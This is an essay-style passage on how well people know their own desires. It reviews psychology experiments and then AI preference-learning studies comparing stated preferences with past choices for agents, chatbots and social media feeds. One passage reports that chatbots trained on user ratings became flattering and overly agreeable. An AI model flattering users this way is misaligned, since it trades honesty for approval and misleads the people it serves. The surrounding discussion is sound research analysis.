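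Some of the experiments they reviewed are less reassuring. In 1969, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was mostly just curious. The people given the weaker reason learned faster the second time and had a weaker skin response to the shocks, as though the shocks hurt less. The usual explanation is that they justified agreeing to continue by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet when asked, they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did.

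Stuart Valins and Alice Ray (1967) played people who were afraid of snakes what was supposedly their own heartbeat, which stayed calm while they looked at pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat, but when asked directly, they didn't report being less frightened. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most studies of this kind. In the five studies for which they could get the figures, people's reports of their state had almost no correlation with their behaviour.

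These experiments treat behaviour as the truth, which is debatable. Someone may go closer to a snake because she is less afraid, or because she is just as afraid but has decided to be brave. As with Pam's coffee, her behaviour fits both explanations. The experimenters were also looking for small changes they had produced with a trick, and nobody doubts that these people knew they were afraid of snakes.

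People seem to do worse when they describe their desires in general terms. The psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked men and women what attracted them in a partner, and then recorded whom they chose at a speed-dating event. Men typically said looks were crucial, and women put earning potential first. These statements didn't predict whom they chose, or whom they dated over the following month. This result gives us a reason to doubt a woman's description of her type, but not her statement after the event that she would like to see Tom again.

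### Why she chose it

Nisbett and Wilson's main evidence is about the reasons people give for their choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

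In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. This pair was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Such pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of the students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

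People also claimed influences that weren't there. A group of 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving.

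According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain their own reactions are mostly judging what would be a plausible cause. For example, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then used private knowledge only to check that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

If this is right, a stranger should be able to guess a person's reasons about as well as she can report them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Women read the application, judged the applicant in four ways, and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other women, the observers, guessed how such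 details would influence their own judgements, without reading the application. The true influence of a detail was the difference it made to the readers' average judgement.

| Judgement | Correlation between readers' reports and true influences | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much the reader likes her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
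| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers and observers were both right about intelligence, because it is common knowledge that good grades suggest it. On the other three judgements, the readers were no more accurate than the observers, and both groups did poorly. The result for liking matters most here because liking is the closest of the four to a desire. The readers could say how much they liked the applicant but couldn't identify what had made them like her.

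Each of these correlations compares averages for only five details, so a single unusual detail could change it a great deal. Other psychologists soon reanalysed the data and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes. They also complained that several of the experiments had used the wrong statistical tests.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that their own results could reflect what people thought the experimenter wanted to hear. It also argues that agreement between readers and observers doesn't prove that the readers were guessing too, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons.

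Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some weaknesses in their work. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were no better at predicting the influences than their subjects were at reporting them. They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that their experiments couldn't show that people are *never* right about their mental processes. In 2002 Wilson admitted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

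### Choice blindness

Most of these experiments can only show that a group is wrong on average. If 20 students say Tide when 10 would have said it anyway, we can't tell which of them the word pairs influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't be true.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. The researchers had seen where each person pointed, so they knew which face that person had chosen.

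People noticed only 46 of the 354 of these swaps that were analysed, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including everything they reported in interviews afterwards brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

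Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between people's explanations of their real choices and their explanations of choices they hadn't made. Some of the latter were clearly invented to fit the photograph in front of them, as when someone who has chosen a blonde says she liked the woman's dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice. One person, for example, praised a woman's smile while looking at a photograph of someone solemn.

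Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*, and it also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched samples of two consumer goods, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. But detection rates vary a great deal. In *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), people giving their opinion of faces missed only 27 per cent of the swaps at the time.

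### Whether people notice and say nothing

People who notice that something is wrong don't always mention it. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether this could explain the earlier results. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one in 8 of the 30 trials. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Once told of the trick, they looked through all the pairs and identified 84 per cent of the swapped ones. Only 7 per cent of the swaps went unreported both during the experiment and afterwards.

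Ten people never objected during the experiment, yet on average they later identified between six and seven of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to making up reasons. One person was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, but then explained why she liked the photographs. People's pupils also widened when they saw the wrong photograph, even if they said nothing about it.

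It is hard to know how far these figures apply to the 2005 experiment. Eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than three, and each photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds before anyone had to speak. People also took the memory test after hearing about the trick, so they may have worked out some answers then. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed photographs before the researchers explained anything. On the first swap, when nobody had reason to be suspicious, 24 per cent objected and 76 per cent identified it later.

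Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, also found that politeness affects whether people report a swap. In three experiments, people were more likely to report one when the experimenter seemed unreliable. It is easier to tell someone that he has handed you the wrong picture if he already seems prone to mistakes. So the 13 per cent in the original experiment probably measures how often people spoke up. More people noticed the swap, though nobody knows how many more.

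How the experimenter asks also makes a difference. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. That may be right, but someone who has described a choice at length is also more likely to remember which face she chose, so the 80 per cent could reflect better memory of the choice rather than better knowledge of what caused it.

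### Wrong reasons and real desires

Someone who is wrong about why she made a choice can still be right about what she wanted. The participant who pointed at the blonde presumably did find the blonde more attractive. The card trick shows that people can lose track of a choice and invent reasons for it, but not that the choice was mistaken. In the stocking experiment, people believed that the pair on the right was the best but were wrong about what made them believe it.

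A related experiment suggests that people usually keep their opinions despite this kind of trick. Researchers asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale and then explain some of the ratings, three of which the researchers had changed by three points. People missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when they learned that some of the ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they gave the false rating only 3 per cent of the time. Other choice-blindness experiments, however, have found that false feedback can change what people prefer later, so asking someone why she likes a thing she rejected may sometimes lead her to like it.

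Reasons still matter to anyone who wants to predict a person's next choice. If Pam says that she likes a café because it is quiet, a friend will suggest other quiet cafés. If she actually likes it because it is on her way home, his suggestions will be wrong, even though she was right that she likes the café. Her report that she likes it is more trustworthy than her explanation of why, but it covers only that café.

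How much these findings undermine first-person authority also depends on how people know their desires. If people infer their desires from the causes of their thoughts and feelings, as Lawlor says Katherine does, mistakes about causes can lead to mistakes about desires. If they know their desires by making up their minds, as Moran thinks, they can be wrong about what influenced them and still know what they have decided.

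### What she will enjoy

People often choose things because they expect to enjoy them, and we can compare their predictions with how they later feel. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) made this comparison using five-minute speed dates. Before meeting a man, a woman saw either his profile and photograph or only a rating of how much another woman had enjoyed her own date with him. She predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then rated it afterwards. The predictions of women who saw only the rating were off by about half as much as those of women who saw the profile and photograph.

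The comparison involved only 25 dates, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, gave a similar result. In both experiments, most people wrongly believed that information about the event itself would be more useful than somebody else's reaction to it.

The other woman had met the man, while the first woman could only imagine him. The other woman's rating was a good guide, even though she had never tried to work out what the first woman would think, because students at the same university tend to agree about who is good company. It would presumably be a worse guide for someone with unusual tastes.

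These experiments compared forecasts with the woman's own report of how much she had enjoyed the date, so they could show that forecasts were wrong only if those reports were accurate. The results therefore give us a reason to doubt people's predictions of enjoyment, but not their reports of it. They also give us little reason to doubt a woman who says she wants to meet a man, because she can truly want to meet him even if he turns out to be dull.

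Some researchers think that psychologists have exaggerated how bad people's forecasts are. In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues pointed out that many experiments asked people to predict how happy they would be *in general* after some event. People tended to predict how they would feel about the event instead, so their forecasts looked worse than they were. This criticism applies less to the speed-dating study, because the women were predicting how much they would enjoy the date itself.

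### What she will do

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a long series of experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. Participants insisted that the other witnesses hadn't influenced them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to new people and asked them to predict how they and others would behave. The new people all said that other witnesses would make no difference. They were as wrong about themselves as about everyone else, so an observer's prediction would have been no better than the person's own.

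Thinking about the reasons for a preference can also make people's answers predict their behaviour less well. Wilson and colleagues asked people to rate some puzzles and then recorded how long they played with each one. The ratings were a much worse guide to playing time if people had first written down why they liked or disliked the puzzles. Similarly, when couples listed the reasons for their feelings before rating their relationship, the ratings predicted less well whether they would still be together six months later. Thinking about feelings instead of reasons made people's answers match their behaviour better. It is therefore probably better to ask whether a person likes something before asking why.

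People can know what they want and still mispredict what they will do. Alice was right that she wanted the vegetarian café, and her only mistake was predicting that she would walk past the doughnuts. An observer who had watched her on earlier walks might have predicted her lunch better than she did, without knowing any more about what she wanted.

### Friends and relatives as judges

The observers in most of these experiments were strangers, and friends know a person much better. Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared what people know about themselves with what their friends know about them. Each of her 165 participants rated their own personality, and four friends and up to four strangers rated it too. She then gave the participants a series of behavioural tests and treated the results as the truth.

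People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, while their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. For traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, people, their friends and even strangers did equally well. Vazire had predicted this pattern because anxiety is hard for others to see, people badly want to be intelligent and so find it hard to judge their own intelligence, and anyone can see whether somebody talks a lot.

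Vazire studied lasting traits, so applying her results to desires takes some guesswork. Most everyday wants are hard for others to see and nothing to be proud or ashamed of, so the person should know them best. But friends might be better judges of desires that people would like to have or would hate to admit to, such as wanting revenge. Friends might also judge better whether Jim wants to be chief executive, if he would like to think of himself as ambitious.

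When a patient is too ill to communicate, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what she would have wanted. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

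This is a poor result for people who may have known each other for decades. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip will be right half the time, and a simple rule can do better. If three quarters of patients would refuse a treatment, a surrogate who always guesses "refuse" will be right 75 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patient. Surrogates may make errors partly because they use themselves as a model, as Jim does with Pam. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted.

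The review treats patients' answers as the truth, so it can show how often relatives disagree with them but not how often the patients themselves are wrong. The patients were also imagining a future illness, which may be as hard as imagining a date with a stranger. Some researchers have since asked whether an AI system could predict people's answers better than those close to them do.

In the table, "truth" means whatever the researchers compared the answers with.

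| Kind of report | What served as the truth | Who does better, and by how much | How far the finding reaches to present desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What I feel now (shocks and snakes) | Behaviour and bodily reactions | No comparison with observers; reports had almost no correlation with behaviour | Directly, but behaviour is a doubtful standard and the changes were small |
| What I look for in a partner | Choices at a speed-dating event | No comparison with observers; people's statements didn't predict their choices | To general claims about one's tastes, but not to wanting a particular person |
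| Why I judged as I did (Nisbett and Wilson) | The measured effect of each detail | About equal: for intelligence, 0.94 for the person and 0.98 for observers; both poor on the rest | Not far, since a person can want something and be wrong about why |
| Which option I chose (Johansson and colleagues; Grassi and colleagues) | The option the person selected | No comparison with observers; people reported at most 26 per cent of swaps in 2005 and 92 per cent in 2025, counting later reports | Not far, though weak preferences may be easier to change |
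| What I will enjoy (Gilbert and colleagues) | The person's own rating afterwards | Forecasts based on another person's rating had about half the error | To wants that depend on expected enjoyment; reports of present enjoyment are taken as correct |
| What I will do (Latané and Darley) | What people did in the experiments | Equal: people were wrong about themselves and about others | Not far, since people don't always do what they want |
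| What I am like (Vazire) | Behavioural tests | The person for anxiety, friends for intelligence and creativity, equal for talkativeness | By analogy: the person should know most everyday wants best, but perhaps not flattering or shameful ones |
| Which treatment I would want (Shalowitz and colleagues) | The patient's own answer | The patient, by definition; surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time | Shows how often people close to her misjudge her wishes, but not how often she does |

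## What an AI system learns from choices and from statements

When psychologists compare self-reports with behaviour, they usually have to reduce the reports to numbers on a scale. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read a person's description of her wishes in her own words and try to act on it. It can also read a list of her past choices, so researchers can give the same model either the description or the list and see which helps it more.

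Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, begin with a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would never have wanted but didn't think to rule out. It might have learned this from a record of her earlier bookings.

### Thirteen gambles and a prompt

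Ellis and Huang tested the idea with gambles for real money. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent, in ordinary language, how to choose lotteries for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Afterwards they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries.

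The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the person's 13 earlier choices and the other received the prompt the person had written, and each predicted the 13 later choices. The bonus payment could depend on an agent's decision, so people had a reason to write a useful prompt. They didn't know that the researchers would use their later choices to grade the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices fit what they had written.

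| Information about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, analysed with a standard economic model | 75% |

The agent could predict many choices without knowing anything about the person, because almost anyone would prefer some lotteries to others. The prompt added 6 points to that baseline, and the choices added 9. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder pairs, where people differ more.

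The economic model in the last row is a small example of IRL. It describes each person's attitude to risk with a single number, uses the Boltzmann rule to allow for errors, and fits the number to her 13 choices. The language model did about as well without being told to use such a formula.

Ellis and Huang then looked into why people's prompts did worse. They gave Claude each person's 13 choices and had it write a prompt under the same instructions the people had received. An agent with one of these prompts did about as well as an agent with the choices, so a page of text can hold nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human prompts. Words such as "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in the human prompts, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's.

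The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, which again scored higher with the choices than with the human prompts. But it did no better with prompts it wrote itself than with the human ones. Its score rose to 74 per cent when it received Claude's prompts instead, so the weakness was in GPT's writing. When the models had both a prompt and the choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT 49 per cent.

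The difference averaged three points but varied a good deal between people. The choices were the better guide for 46 per cent of people and the prompt for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. The choices had their largest advantage among people who showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when they have to choose between a 25 per cent chance of the smaller and a 20 per cent chance of the larger. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so according to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, someone who prefers the smaller prize in the first should also prefer it in the second.

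Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals of this general kind in each person's first 13 choices. Each reversal lowered the score of the agent with the prompt by 4.1 points, and that of the agent with the choices by only 2.6. Among people with no reversals, the agents' scores did not detectably differ. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse have more complicated preferences. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to say how much different sums are worth to her, but someone who doesn't may also have to explain how she weighs probabilities.

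### Knowing a desire and describing it

The experiment compared answers about particular cases with a general description, more than it compared behaviour with speech. A person who clicks on the left-hand lottery is answering the question "Which of these do you want?", and she could just as well have answered it aloud. In effect, one agent had 13 of these answers and the other had a general description. The results may therefore not be further evidence that people don't know what they want.

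People can often judge particular cases well even when they are bad at giving general descriptions. Any native speaker of English can hear that "a red big bus" is wrong, though few can state the rule about the order of adjectives, and nobody concludes that they don't know English. Similarly, Jim has first-person authority when he says that he wants tea, even though he would probably do badly if he tried to write a rule that predicted every drink he would choose next month.

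Claude's prompts don't show how much people knew, either. Claude inferred the descriptions from people's choices, as an outside observer would. The agents would score the same whether a person recognised her description at once as what she had been trying to say or learned something new from it.

Ellis and Huang also asked people which of the two agents should choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that turned out to be better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most people did pick the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake was in their expectations. But each agent made only 13 predictions, so a single one changes its score by nearly eight points, while the average difference between the agents was three points. Chance must therefore often have determined which agent was better. Nobody could have predicted that in advance,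 so the result is weak evidence of a serious failure of self-knowledge.

### What people say they value in a chatbot

Two chatbot answers can differ in many more ways than two lotteries, which differ only in their prizes and probabilities. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, covers 1,500 people who first said how important it was to them that an AI system had qualities such as being factual, safe or creative. They then put their own questions to several chatbots at once and rated the answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of the rated answers, from 1,396 people.

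They tested whether people who call a quality important also give higher ratings to answers that have it. The result depended on how they measured the quality. They first used simple measures of the text, such as counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and phrases that expressed caution for "safe". People's stated priorities had almost no bearing on how much they rewarded these features. The average link was 0.08, where zero means no relation, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

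The researchers then measured the same qualities by how strongly other participants thought each chatbot had them, and the average link rose to 0.93. When they deliberately compared each priority with the chatbots' scores on a different quality, the average link fell to −0.06.

So people who say they value factual answers tend to favour chatbots that others find factual. Counting capital letters was a poor measure of what they meant, and a researcher who had used only that measure might have concluded that people don't know their own priorities. The comparison unfairly favours the second measure, because it averages many people's opinions. Chatbots that are good in one respect also tend to be good in others. After Chen and colleagues removed this general quality, the link fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero.

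Length mattered more than any other feature of the text, though the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points out of 100. Some people had mentioned length in their written comments. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the surveyed qualities didn't predict these differences at all. The software that searched the comments missed about four fifths of the requests about length, so the finding rests mainly on the most explicit ones.

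The reasons people gave for preferring an answer closely matched how good they thought it was in the respect they named, but had little to do with the measured features of the text. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this. For example, answers with lists and headings tended to strike people as more helpful. A person can truthfully say she chose an answer because it seemed helpful without realising that the bullet points made it seem so.

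The results are discouraging for anyone hoping to tailor a chatbot to its user. A statistical model with no information about the individual ranked 65.8 per cent of pairs of answers correctly. Adding people's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and neither did inferring their priorities on the same features from their other ratings. The largest gain from any kind of personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 770. Better modelling of what people in general like raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

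Chen and colleagues still found lasting differences in taste between people, especially in how much they liked long answers. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is far too little to estimate one person's taste. When the researchers made separate estimates from two halves of each person's conversations, the correlation was only about 0.02. Their simulations gave similarly low figures even when the simulated people had real and stable tastes.

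In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the same people back two years later to talk to four versions of a chatbot, without telling them which was which. Training a chatbot on everybody's earlier ratings raised its score by 4.3 points out of 100, and further adapting it to the participant's own ratings added only another 1.5. A version that received a written description of the participant scored 3.6 points below the original. This is weak evidence against using descriptions, because that version also gave shorter answers, which accounted for much of the drop. Some of the descriptions contained only facts such as age and occupation, and the rest included an AI-written summary of the participant's wishes and past conversations.

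Choices seem to predict preferences much better than statements do in *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025). Sixty readers filled in a questionnaire about their reading habits and tastes, then chose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. A neural network trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8 per cent of the remaining ten. A language model given only the questionnaire answers and some demographic facts predicted 61.4 per cent.

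But the researchers trained the network in several rounds and reported the round that did best on the test passages, which inflates its score. A simpler method, whose score was not inflated in this way, got only about 62 per cent from the same choices. A language model also got 61.4 per cent when it read a profile that another model had written from a reader's 90 choices. The advantage of choices over the questionnaire is therefore probably much smaller than 14 points. The questionnaire was also poorly suited to the task, because it asked about things like favourite genres and gripping plots, and a 150-word passage has little room to develop a gripping plot.

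### When behaviour misleads

In all these experiments, people compared the options deliberately, but social media companies learn from much quicker behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. For each of 806 users in the United States, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

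Overall, users liked the posts from Twitter's ranking only slightly better than recent posts, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they liked its political posts less than recent political posts, by 0.18. The ranking favoured posts that were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and users said that its posts made them feel worse about that side. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. A system that treated this extra time as evidence of what people want would infer that they wanted political posts that they said they would rather not see.

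In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the X feeds of 715 American users. They attribute the mismatch between the feeds and users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of how more engagement can leave people worse off. The user in the model has impulses that can conflict with her considered wishes, and the platform sees only what she does. Suppose that, in her considered judgement, the first post she reads is worth 3 points and every further post takes away 1, because she has better things to do. She would like to stop after the first post, but after each post there is some chance that she reads the next one on impulse.

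If that chance is one half, she reads two posts on average and is 2 points ahead. If the platform finds more tempting posts and the chance rises to nine in ten, she reads ten posts on average and is 6 points behind. Her reading has increased fivefold, which looks like a great success in the platform's records.

She would also read more if the platform found posts that were worth her time, and then she would be better off. We can't tell these two cases apart from how much she reads, but we might from whether she comes back. A person can scroll on impulse and still decide deliberately whether to open the app tomorrow, much as Beth planned a route that avoided the doughnuts. Milli and colleagues mention a method by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits as this kind of evidence.

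Asking people what they want has drawbacks too, because their considered wishes may well include hearing mostly from those who agree with them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts in each user's feed by that user's own answers, the feed became less angry and hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a larger selection might have given a different result.

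### Choosing the yardstick

To judge whether a person's choices or her statements are the better source, researchers need some standard for what she really wanted. They treat behaviour as the truth if they score predictions by her later choices, and her word as the truth if they score them by what she endorses.

Ellis and Huang graded their agents against people's later choices, so the agent that had seen earlier choices already had a sample of the behaviour it would be graded on. Any mistake that a person made in both rounds counted in that agent's favour. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payment" and means it, but is drawn to safe options whenever she sees them. The agent given her choices learns to predict this, while the agent given her prompt loses points for doing what she asked. If the researchers had shown her both agents' picks and asked which she stood by,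 she might well have preferred the ones that followed her prompt.

This could account for much of the result, since choices outperformed prompts most clearly among people with Allais-type reversals. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagree about whether such choices are mistakes, so the advantage of choices over prompts comes largely from the people whose choices are hardest to classify as wishes or errors. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation, or the desire to look good, makes what she says differ from what she does.

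Milli and colleagues chose the opposite standard and treated users' answers as the truth. By that standard, Twitter's ranking did badly with political posts, though it would have done well if they had scored it by time spent on the site. Users' answers seem a better guide here than the time they spent. Some users may claim to dislike political quarrels because they would like to be the sort of person who does, as a defender of the ranking could argue, but the survey asked about particular posts they had just read, and people are usually most reliable about particular wants in the present.

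A rating falls between a choice and a statement. Chen and colleagues count ratings as revealed preferences, but a person who gives an answer 80 out of 100 is also telling the researchers what she thinks of it. Ratings have their own weaknesses as a standard. The chatbots that Kirk and colleagues trained on ratings flattered people more and agreed with them too readily, and participants tended to rate flattering answers higher. If ratings show what people want, then people want flattery, though most would presumably deny it if asked. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of giving it to them.

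Statements can do almost perfectly when judged by whether people later endorse them. Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half of the participants also edited the text when they had the chance, though the changes were mostly small. But this test only compares what a person said before with what she says now. In experiments on choice blindness, people often accepted choices they had never made, so it is unsurprising that they accept statements they did write.

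Behaviour in the same experiment often did not match people's judgements. The chatbot that a person talked to first, or wrote the most to, was the one she judged best in only 30 to 39 per cent of cases, when picking one of the four at random would give 25 per cent. People probably wrote more to a chatbot for all sorts of reasons, including that it had misunderstood them. Someone who trusted behaviour could instead say that people misjudged which chatbot they liked, but that seems less likely.

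### The limit that inconsistency sets

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, no method could score 100 per cent, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose a person prefers the left-hand lottery and picks it with probability $q$ each time she sees the pair. The best possible prediction is "left" every time, and it is right with probability $q$. If she faces the pair twice and her choices don't influence each other, the probability that they agree is

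$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If $q$ is 0.8, her choice matches her previous one 68 per cent of the time, so a method that copied her previous choice would be right only that often. Nobody can predict her choices with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

Ellis and Huang took five of their first 13 questions from an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva on stochastic choice, the tendency to choose differently when the same question comes up again. This tendency limits how accurately an agent can predict people's choices, but we can't calculate the limit for Ellis and Huang's subjects because they never saw exactly the same pair twice. If it was 80 per cent, an agent could gain at most 15 points over the one that knew nothing. The choices added 9 points and the prompt added 6, so both would look more useful than their scores of 74 and 71 out of 100 suggest.

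Kirk and colleagues measured such a limit. Their participants both ranked and rated four chatbots, and the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then had a language model read each participant's real conversations and play the part of that participant. It picked the right favourite in 40.1 per cent of cases, which is about a third of the way from random guessing (25 per cent) to the participants' own consistency.

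The participants gave their rankings and ratings within minutes of each other. Over months or years, people also change their minds, so the limit on how accurately anyone can predict what a person will want next year is presumably lower. A low score for such a prediction may reflect a real change in what the person wants, and the earlier evidence may have been correct at the time.

A low score can also make a true statement look false. Suppose Pam says she prefers coffee to tea, then chooses coffee on eight of the next ten mornings. On the other two, she may have been distracted or felt like a change. Scored against her choices, her statement is 80 per cent accurate, although she was never wrong about which drink she prefers.

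## Combining actions and statements in one inference

Asking Pam what she prefers doesn't get round the theorem that any reward function fits a person's behaviour under some planner, because speaking is behaviour too. Her policy covers what she would say to every question as well as what she would pour from every pot. The observer in the theorem knows her whole policy, including all her answers, and still can't tell what she wants.

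Suppose a person pours coffee rather than tea and says she prefers it. She may like coffee more and be saying so, or she may like tea more but pour the drink she likes less and misstate her preference. Both explanations fit her action and her statement equally well, so the statement isn't evidence for one over the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider letting people judge their own rationality, but argue that this isn't as simple as it sounds. They cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A machine that treated such assessments as final would infer different values for the same person depending on which question it asked first.

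### What links words to desires

Pam's words are evidence about her desires only if the machine assumes some connection between the two. The obvious assumption is that people's sincere statements about what they want now are usually true, which is close to the presumption that Davidson defended. This assumption is also normative, because it counts saying "tea" while wanting tea as a success and saying "tea" while wanting coffee as an error. It makes the hypothesis that Pam always says the opposite of what she prefers improbable before the machine has any data.

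Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labels that programmers attach to training data, such as the word "cat" on a photograph of a cat. They think a machine needs at least some labels to learn human values, but that the full list of assumptions would be far too complex to write out by hand. A presumption about speech helps because this single assumption turns every sincere sentence into a label, and people supply the sentences themselves. They can also label their own mistakes, as Pam would if she said she drinks coffee only out of habit. But people are worse at explaining their choices than at saying what they want, so the labels they give their own mistakes deserve less trust.

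Davidson argued that people couldn't understand one another without the presumption, and his argument applies to machines too. A machine understands the word "tea" only because it learned the word from people who mostly used it for tea.

But this argument guarantees less than the machine needs. The word "tea" keeps its meaning as long as people are mostly right about what is in the pot, even if they are often wrong about which pot they would enjoy more. Everyone at the speed-dating event understood what "good looks" and "earning potential" meant, yet what people said about these qualities didn't predict whom they chose. The presumption also covers only sincere statements, and it leaves open whether "usually true" means 60 per cent of the time or 99. It seems best to start from the presumption and use evidence to judge how far to trust people on each topic.

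### Pam says she prefers tea

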